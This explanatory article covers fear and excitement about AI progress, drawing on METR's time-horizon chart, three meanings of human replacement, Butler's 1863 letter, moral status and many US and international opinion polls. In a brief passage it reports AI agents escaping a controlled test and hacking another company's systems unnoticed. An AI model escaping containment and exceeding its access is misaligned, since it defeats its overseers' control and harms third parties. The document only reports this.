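# Fear and Excitement About AI Progress, and Whether Humans Should Welcome Being Replaced

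## What is meant by fearing AI progress and by welcoming replacement?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions. Most people now associate the term with language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text or computer code. These models have improved steadily for years, which alarms some people and thrills others, though many feel both. Pollsters have tracked how many people lean each way.

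Much of the argument is about replacement. If machines come to do everything humans do, and do it better, humans may no longer be needed. Most people assume this would be bad. A few writers do not, and some of them would be content for AI to take humanity's place altogether. It is hard to judge between these views as they stand, because "fear" and "replacement" can each mean several things.

### Incremental progress

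AI progress is mostly incremental, meaning that it comes through many successive steps rather than a single decisive breakthrough. It can still be fast, since the steps may come every few months.

The best-known picture of AI progress is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, describes METR as an obscure nonprofit with a staff of 30 in Berkeley, California. METR tests other organisations' models and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the large AI companies.

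*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed rating a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the time horizon at a 50% success rate and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

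A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, not the model's. METR notes on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that when models succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at a little over two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

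The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives later estimates in round numbers. GPT-4, from March 2023, managed tasks that take a programmer 4 minutes. The figure was 3 hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in about three years, and no single model accounts for all of it. METR's researchers found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Two doublings between August 2025 and February 2026 would be faster, at about one every three months.

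It is less certain that they really happened. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the range of values that its data leave plausible, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fitting the curve requires some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved several of METR's hardest tasks. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

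In November 2026, METR published an update on the skills that matter for AI research and development, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that require judgement. Models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. When METR had them design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

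The hours on the chart are also not an even scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

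The chart is also about software. METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and the professionals it times are new to each task, more like new hires than experienced colleagues. The chart is therefore good evidence that AI is improving steadily and quickly at a certain kind of task, but much weaker evidence about replacement in any sense of the word.

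### Three things called replacement

*Economic obsolescence* means that human labour is no longer needed, though humans live on. Machines can bring in the crops and run the hospitals whether or not anyone turns up for work. People might be comfortable or destitute, depending largely on who owns the machines and how the owners share the proceeds.

*Loss of influence* means that what people want comes to have little effect on the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without a coup if companies, newspapers, ministries and courts hand AI one decision after another, each time because it decides better or more cheaply. Writers on AI call this process gradual disempowerment.

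*Succession* is AI taking humanity's place as the main or only form of intelligent life. It could happen through a massacre, as people tend to picture, but humans could also dwindle over centuries by having few children, or survive as a small group while AI does most of the world's thinking.

A person can welcome one of these and dread another. A warehouse packer with a bad back might welcome economic obsolescence, as long as his rent is paid, without wanting his grandchildren to be the last people on Earth. A surgeon who thinks little of politicians might gladly give up some human influence by letting an AI draw up the national budget, but dread becoming obsolete in her own operating theatre. Someone else might accept that AIs will have succeeded humans in ten thousand years, but fear disempowerment in the near future, with his own children living as well-fed dependants whose votes change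 nothing.

The outcomes are linked. People whose work nobody needs have lost one way of making others listen to them, and a humanity without influence would struggle to prevent its own replacement. These are disputable claims about causes, and they do not follow from the meaning of the words.

Loss of influence is the least familiar of the three, but Samuel Butler described it early and very clearly in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. Butler, an English writer, signed it "Cellarius". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, recounts that he had obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in the colony. His letter applied Darwin's idea to machines, tracing the development of the lever into the engines of the giant steamship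 *Great Eastern*, and of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century into the pocket watch. He argued that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals and plants. Since people improved their machines daily, Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that machines would eventually become supreme. Humans would then be to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

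Butler used the word "successors", but in the future he described, humans survive and have plenty of work because the machines depend on them for fuel, repairs and the building of new machines. Humans are no longer in charge, which is a loss of control rather than full succession or economic obsolescence. Butler even thought they would probably be better off, as farm animals (in his opinion) do well under kind owners. Yet he ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, humanity's servitude had already begun.

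It is hard to say how far Butler was joking, because in the same letter he regrets that courtship between steam engines still looks remote. He later used the material in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, as John Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, a page on a Dickinson College history site.

### Feeling, forecast and value judgement

Someone who says "I am afraid of AI" may be reporting a feeling, making a forecast or passing a value judgement. People often mean all three at once, so the differences are easy to miss.

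A feeling is a state of the person who has it. It can be strong or weak, and it may or may not fit the facts. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that METR's chart provokes "excitement and unease" among people who follow AI. A reader learns something about those people from this, but very little about AI.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and events can show it to be wrong. Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, when the leading model's time horizon was about five hours, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with low and high estimates of 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so one more doubling would reach her figure with some ten months to spare. Cotra, who by then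 worked at METR, did not take the exact number literally because it was so noisy. But she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, and that conclusion did not depend on whether she was pleased or appalled.

A value judgement says that an outcome would be good or bad. Measurement cannot settle it, though it can show which outcomes are worth judging. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes how people who share METR's chart draw opposite morals from it. Some expect AI to replace a large part of the world's office workers, and worse things to follow. Others expect automation across the whole economy and look forward to a life of plenty without compulsory work. Part of this is a difference in forecast, since only the pessimists foresee a catastrophe. But on the central point, that machines will take over the work, the two groups agree, and they differ on whether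 to be glad. (Witkin himself thinks the chart tells us almost nothing about whether either future will come.)

In his letter, Butler predicts that machines will rule and treat humans kindly, yet he concludes that humans should fight them to the death. That conclusion requires a further premise, which he never argued for, roughly that it matters for humans to be in charge even if they would be happier otherwise. A reader could accept his entire forecast but reject this premise and look forward to the machines' arrival, and more evidence about machines would not resolve that disagreement.

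People can also mistake a lack of fear for approval of being replaced. Someone may be unafraid because they expect little from AI, and would be horrified to learn that it was about to do everything.

### Moral status

Judgements about succession depend heavily on whether the machines themselves have what philosophers call moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status when it matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. For example, a dog has moral status if there is a reason to spare it pain for its own sake, and not only because its owner would be upset.

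A text from Cambridge University Press links moral status to interests. A being has an interest when things can go well or badly for it. Cars and paintings have no interests, which would explain why they lack moral status. A scratch on a car is bad for the owner, not for the car. An AI system's skill at software tasks does not show whether anything can go well or badly for it, and that question remains open.

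Whether humans should welcome replacement depends heavily on whether AI has moral status. If it has none, a world after succession might be full of intelligent activity but contain nobody who matters, and it is difficult to see for whose sake anyone should welcome it. If AI does have moral status, its gains matter too, and the question is how to weigh them against human losses.

Philosophers disagree about how to weigh the interests of beings with moral status. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, count the welfare of every such being toward the total. Others hold that moral status creates duties that take priority over total welfare. Many of them refer to a highest degree, full moral status, which people widely agree adult humans have and which carries a very strong presumption against killing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one may not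 ordinarily kill a being with full moral status even to save several others like it. On this view, granting AI even full moral status would not in itself permit killing humans to make room for it.

Some reasons to protect someone, though, do not come from moral status. A parent has the same reason as everyone else not to kill her child, and a further reason because the child is hers. People might likewise have reasons to side with humanity that do not depend on ranking AI lower in moral status.

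The presumption against killing also protects individuals who exist. Humans could die out without anyone being killed, by having fewer and fewer children until none were left, and anyone who objected to that would need a different argument. They might argue that the human species matters for its own sake, in addition to the people who belong to it. Philosophers agree far less about whether a species can have moral status than about whether adult humans do.

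## How many people are worried about AI, and how many are excited?

In the United States, about half of adults are more worried than excited about AI, and fewer than one in ten are more excited than worried. These figures come from Pew Research Center, which has polled Americans on this since 2021. Opinion in the rest of the world is harder to summarise because two large international surveys from 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

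### Pew's figures since 2021

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveys members of a standing panel recruited at random. The latest round ran from 22 to 28 June 2026 and had 3,488 respondents, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table gives percentages of US adults and omits the 2% or fewer who did not answer.

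| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the concerned share rose by 14 points. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and that variation could be sampling error. Over the same three years, AI improved a great deal, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows.

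Pew's change of wording after the first survey cannot explain the jump. The 2021 survey briefly defined AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do, then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" rather than AI. The December 2022 survey used the new wording and got almost the same result. The jump came afterwards, with the wording unchanged. A likelier cause is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched about two weeks before the December 2022 survey and that many people tried or read about in the following months, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

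The total has stayed flat since 2023 partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. The concerned share of adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, as Pew Research Center reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Adults under 30 used to be the most enthusiastic age group, but the share who were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

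Democrats and Republicans also moved in opposite directions. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of Democrats who are concerned rose from 46% in 2023 to 56% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% to 49%. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose by 18 points, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14. Concern among moderates in both parties did not change significantly. Because worry grew in some groups and shrank in others while AI steadily progressed, progress alone is unlikely to determine how people feel.

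### How wording changes the answer

Answers to a single question are weak evidence of what people think, even if pollsters repeat it often. In the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compiled five recent surveys of Americans that used different questions about AI. In all five, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. The sizes of the two groups varied widely, as four of the surveys show.

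One of the four surveys is Pew's. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey by the polling company Gallup and Bentley University. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from a panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The fourth, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a telephone survey of 1,397 adults.

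| Survey, 2026 | What people judged | Negative (%) | Middle answer (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's own daily lives | 55 | none offered | 34 |

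The share of Americans who take a favourable view of AI therefore ranges from 9% to 34%, depending on the survey. The biggest difference between the surveys is whether they offer a middle answer. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked whether AI does more harm or good, but only Gallup let people answer that the two were equal, and 52% did. If Quinnipiac's respondents held the same opinions but lacked that option, the 52% would have split into about 16 points for harm, 25 for good and 11 for no opinion. The comparison is rough, since Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and Gallup about AI's effects in general, but if anything it suggests that people who choose the middle answer lean towards seeing AI as good.

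Pew's question also makes people weigh concern against excitement, though they may feel plenty of both. Quinnipiac asked about each feeling separately. In March, 80% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35% were very or somewhat excited about it. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% must be both. The share who feel some excitement is about four times Pew's 9%, but concern is still more than twice as common.

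Wording may also explain why the surveys disagree about recent trends. Pew found almost no change between 2025 and 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in Gallup's surveys and from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's. Perhaps people's expectations of AI have worsened more than their feelings about it, though differences between the samples could also explain the gap. Gallup's figure had been 40% in 2023, so the recent rise reversed most of an earlier fall. Gallup and Pew do agree about young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

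All five surveys in Roser's comparison are probability-based, which means that chance decides whom the pollsters approach. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, and the others use panels recruited at random, mostly by mail. Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. A pollster can weight an opt-in sample to get the right proportions of women, graduates and pensioners, but cannot correct for whatever made people sign up. Some members may also answer without reading the questions. Roser mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

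An error of that size would be larger than most of the changes in opinion about AI. It would matter most for rare answers, such as strong enthusiasm, because a few careless respondents can double a small percentage. Opt-in polls are more useful when they agree with better surveys, or when the majorities they find are very large.

### Pace, survival and jobs

General questions about concern don't show what people are concerned about. Pollsters have also asked whether AI is moving too fast, whether it might threaten humanity's survival and whether it will take jobs.

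Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought it was too fast. President Trump, a Republican, opposes slowing down because he fears China will gain an advantage, and some voters may take their view of AI from their party. But Republicans who think AI is developing too fast still greatly outnumber Americans of any party who want it to speed up.

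In a September edition of *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. The strictest, which 30% chose, was to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, so no option was a permanent halt. Another 47% wanted companies to slow down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

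Other pollsters got lower or higher figures by offering different choices. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 1,001 registered voters could choose only between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Support for a slowdown varies too much to give an exact figure, from just over half to four-fifths, but in each poll it is a majority and the opposition is much smaller.

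The main finding of *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) was also that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This September poll is weaker evidence than the random samples because CBS ran it with YouGov, whose panel members sign themselves up.

Most people Quinnipiac polled in September were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Only 11% were not concerned at all. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk of this kind. That is a fair reading if "risk" means a possibility, but it doesn't follow that 73% expect a catastrophe. The question contains both "could" and "potentially", and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably be somewhat concerned.

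In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do any harm. CBS News also found that more people worry about misuse than about AI models acting on their own, although most worry about that too. A truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press brought up *The Terminator*, but his main worry was losing his job.

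Three pollsters found similarly large majorities of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expect more jobs, 10% expect little difference and 14% are not sure. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found that 79% expect a reduction. Quinnipiac set no period and got 70%, up from 56% in a poll taken less than a year before. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who expect fewer jobs rose by 17 points in two years, to 75%, while the share of Republicans barely changed.

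People are much less worried about their own jobs, and many who expect AI to destroy jobs don't expect to lose theirs. In March, Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. Annenberg asked more broadly whether people worried that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours, and found 29% of all adults worried and 41% not worried. The other 30% were not working, so about two in five workers were worried. That is well above Quinnipiac's figure, probably because it is easier to imagine losing some hours than having one's occupation disappear.

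These answers are also far from a prediction that people will become economically obsolete, since someone can expect fewer jobs in 2046 and still expect most adults to have one. The polls don't show whether people would mind having less work if they had enough to live on, because the pollsters asked what will happen to the number of jobs, not what would be good.

### Did news of rogue agents change opinion?

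Americans had new reasons to worry about AI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, without either company noticing at first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist there, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%.

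Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after these events, in March and September. In March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought the reverse. In September the figures were 53% and 34%. The March poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the two-point fall could be due to chance. The share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points in the previous year.

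The news may still have had an effect. The question is about day-to-day life, and a person could be horrified by the hacking without expecting it to change their own routine. The question about human survival would be a better test, but Quinnipiac's March report has no figure to compare with September's 73%.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of Americans who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But with 1,277 respondents, the three-point rise could easily be chance. Most people probably hadn't missed the news that large AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, since 69% said they had followed it.

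Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice, in February and March and again in June and July. The share expecting AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, which is not a significant change. The second round ended on 19 July, too early for most of the summer's news. Over the same few months, opposition to building new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could evidently detect a change in opinion. People's overall view of AI seems harder to change than their view of a local data centre, which may raise their electricity bills. That was the most common objection when Quinnipiac asked opponents of local data centres for their reasons.

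### Opinion in other countries

American opinion about AI is atypical. In September 2026, Gallup published a survey of at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries about their feelings toward AI. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of them. On average, 72% of people felt curious, happy or excited, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. In China and Vietnam, more than 90% thought AI would mostly make daily life better. In the United States, only 36% thought AI was mostly helpful rather than harmful.

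Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, likewise reports that optimism outweighs concern across these countries. The seven wealthy Western countries in the survey dominate the list of the most concerned, with the United States at the top. Gallup conducted the survey with Microsoft, which sells AI. This is a reason to look for independent figures, though it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

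Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), published in the same month, also covers 37 countries but shows much less positive views. Across those countries, a median of 37% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 41% are equally concerned and excited. Israel is the only country where the excited outnumber the concerned.

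The two surveys cover different sets of countries, and Pew's leaves out China and Vietnam, but that can't fully explain the difference in results. In Nigeria and Singapore, which both surveys cover, more than two-thirds of Gallup's respondents expected AI to make daily life mostly better, while in Pew's survey the excited did not outnumber the concerned in either country.

Differences between the questions explain much of the remaining gap between the two surveys' results. Gallup counted curiosity as a positive feeling, but people are often curious about things that frighten them. Gallup's two averages also add up to 113%, so some people must have reported both positive and negative feelings. Many of them would presumably have answered "equally concerned and excited" to Pew's question. Together, the surveys suggest that a large part of the world is both interested in AI and uneasy about it.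 Neither survey supports the idea that most people outside the West are simply enthusiastic.

People in rich countries do worry more about AI, though the gap is smaller than Gallup's ranking suggests. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income with 18 middle-income countries. The median share of adults who are mainly concerned is 40% in the high-income group and 31% in the middle-income group. Excitement hardly differs, at 14% and 13%. But in the middle-income countries, a median of 28% had heard nothing about AI, compared with 9% in the high-income ones. Low worry in a country may therefore mean that people like what they know of AI, or that they know very little about it.

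The gap is larger for job losses, which a median of 55% expect in the high-income countries and 36% in the others. Here too, more people in the middle-income countries were unsure. Such forecasts don't always match how people feel about AI. South Koreans are among the most likely in Pew's survey to expect AI to lead to job losses and more inequality, but among the least likely to be mainly concerned about it. In South Korea, 61% are equally concerned and excited, and 21% are mainly excited.

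National averages also make countries look more uniform than they are. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries on attitudes to driverless cars, robot surgery and AI taking over jobs. Nationality was a weak guide to people's answers, since differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation. The rest was among people living in the same country.

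### AI experts and the public

AI experts are more positive about AI than the general public. *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds* reports the main results of a 2025 comparison in which Pew asked a sample of AI experts and American adults the same question about concern and excitement. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited, while 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned. The experts' hopes included better medicine and the automation of repetitive tasks. Both groups worried about false information, impersonation and the misuse of personal data, but the public was far more concerned about job losses.

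This comparison is too weak to show that fear of AI comes from ignorance and would fade if people learned more. People rarely devote a career to a technology they dislike, so many of the experts were probably excited before they knew very much. They may also stand to gain from AI in ways that a truck driver does not. And fewer than half of the experts sampled (47%) are mainly excited.

### How strongly people feel, and what they would give up

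Pew's question doesn't separate mild concern about AI from severe concern, but other surveys give some idea of how strongly people feel. In March, 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned about AI and 6% were very excited. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey, which Roser includes in his comparison, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Only a minority of Americans feel strongly about AI, and the great majority of those who do feel negatively about it.

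Worry about AI can also deepen without spreading to more people. The Fox News poll of December 2025 found that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, while Pew's figures barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The pollsters used different samples and questions, so the contrast proves little. But both results could be right if people who were already concerned became more so, a change that Pew's figures would not show.

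Not all of these opinions are firmly held. Annenberg compared the answers that more than 1,000 people gave about AI's future effect on the country in its two rounds, a few months apart. The correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the answers kept exactly the same pattern. The average hardly changed, so a good many people must have shifted in opposite directions or answered somewhat carelessly.

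The surveys are least informative about what people would sacrifice. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Both questions include a drawback, but it is vague and falls on companies or on the nation. Respondents weren't told what a slowdown would delay, which makes it easy to accept.

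Medicine is the clearest example. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to have a good effect than a bad one, by 57% to 16%. Many people who want AI to slow down must also hope for the treatments it might help find. A pollster could ask how many years they would wait for a new cancer drug in exchange for safer AI, or how much more they would pay for goods to keep human workers employed. The answers would be hypothetical, but they would at least indicate how much people would give up to address their worries.

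People's use of AI does not match their stated views very well. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives rose to 55%, while the share who used it to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%.

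## Why do steady advances frighten some people and encourage others?

Polls measure how many people worry about AI, but they seldom show why. Someone may be afraid because they expect AI to improve very quickly, because it is strange to them, because it threatens their income, or because they distrust whoever controls it. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. One test is American opinion, since concern jumped in 2023 and then stayed level while AI kept improving. Another is the large differences between countries.

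### Seeing a step or a curve

Something that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period, so each increase is larger than the one before. People tend to underestimate such growth, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. In an experiment that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975, people saw an index that had grown by a factor of about 2.7 every year since 1970, and estimated its value for 1979. At that rate, it would have reached about 22,000. Nine in ten people gave less than half that, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

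The same error can make two people expect very different things from AI. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of one hour, which doubles every four months. One observer expects the doubling to continue, while another expects the time horizon to grow by an hour every four months.

| Time from now | Doubling every four months (hours) | Gaining an hour every four months (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 |
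| 4 months | 2 | 2 |
| 8 months | 4 | 3 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4 |
| 2 years | 64 | 7 |

Both observers' forecasts are exactly right after four months. For the two-year mark, the first forecasts a model that can do about a day of a skilled person's work, and the second forecasts one that can do eight days of it. When a new model is released, the first observer sees a small step, while the second sees a point on a steep curve.

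Real errors can be larger than this. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises earlier experiments with a formula. If a quantity grows as e^(*bx*), where *x* counts the periods and *b* sets the rate of growth, people expect it to grow roughly as e^(*βbx*), with *β* typically below 0.2. Someone with a *β* of 0.2 would expect a time horizon of only 2.3 hours after two years. That figure is an illustration, because *β* varied with experimental conditions. But as the paper's title indicates, people did no better when they saw more data points, so a long run of small improvements in AI may not teach them the shape of the trend.

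Some people are better than others at judging exponential growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found less bias among those who knew more mathematics. The way growth is described also affects how well people judge it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told some people that an epidemic was growing by 26% a day and others that it was doubling every three days, which is the same rate. In the first group, 90% of answers were biased, compared with 67% in the second. METR states its trend as a doubling time, so the engineers and forecasters who follow its chart are better placed than most people to see where the trend would lead.

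Correcting people's underestimates of exponential growth can change what they want. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports experiments from 2020 in which Americans underestimated the recent growth in COVID-19 cases by 45.7% on average. Correcting this error made them more willing to support social distancing. But people already agreed that more COVID-19 was bad, whereas faster AI progress could bring both dangerous systems and new medicines sooner. Recognizing how fast AI is advancing may make people feel more strongly about it, but it doesn't determine whether they feel fear or hope.

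People can also reject the conclusions that follow from their own forecasts. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, participants in business professor Nathan Meikle's experiments on attitudes to AI tended to underestimate its abilities, and they rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* similarly criticizes "tsunami optimists", who accept that AI will have a huge impact but ignore the forecasts of its size and timing.

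The person who expects slower growth may still be right, though. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. Their paper came out in February, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for that model fits poorly with an early slowdown, but it is too uncertain to rule one out.

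The public may also expect more than small steps. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and co-authors (2026) compared forecasts from economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, unusually accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Exponential growth bias probably explains some disagreements about when AI will reach a given level, but it doesn't explain well why half of Americans are worried and many others are not.

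### Dread and unfamiliarity

People judge risks by more than the number of deaths they expect. In "Perception of Risk" (*Science*, 1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described two groups of characteristics that shape how people see a hazard. The first, dread, is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and threatens people who never agreed to the risk. The second, unfamiliarity, is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to reveal its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Ordinary people's judgements of risk followed dread especially closely, while experts' judgements were closer to expected annual deaths.

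AI has many of the same characteristics. It is new, few people can see how it reaches its answers, and some of the people who build it warn that it might kill everyone. If Slovic's account applies, fear should depend more on what people can imagine AI doing than on how much the latest model has improved. Fear could rise sharply when people first notice AI and then change little through years of steady progress, because the worst case they imagine stays the same.

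This would also help explain why people can find AI useful and still fear it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February. Thirty percent thought chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 16% who expected a positive one. Good experiences with a chatbot may do little to reassure someone who fears a disaster.

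In a YouGov survey from February and March 2026, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, while 45% were not very or not at all concerned. The exact split is uncertain because YouGov uses an opt-in panel. The question also covered any technology, including nuclear weapons, rather than AI alone.

Slovic's work is about hazards, so it explains less about why AI excites people. Novelty may contribute to excitement as well as fear. A machine that no one fully understands can be frightening and fascinating, and the mix of curiosity and worry in Gallup's international survey suggests that many people have both reactions.

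### Income and self-respect

A new AI model can threaten a person's income and hurt their pride. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that these two threats can lead to opposite preferences. People tended to prefer that other workers be replaced by humans rather than robots, but they tended to prefer a robot when they thought about losing their own job.

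Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by self-respect. Losing a job to a machine or software threatens people's sense of worth less than losing it to another person, which invites an unpleasant comparison. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* explains that this matters more when people imagine their own dismissal than someone else's.

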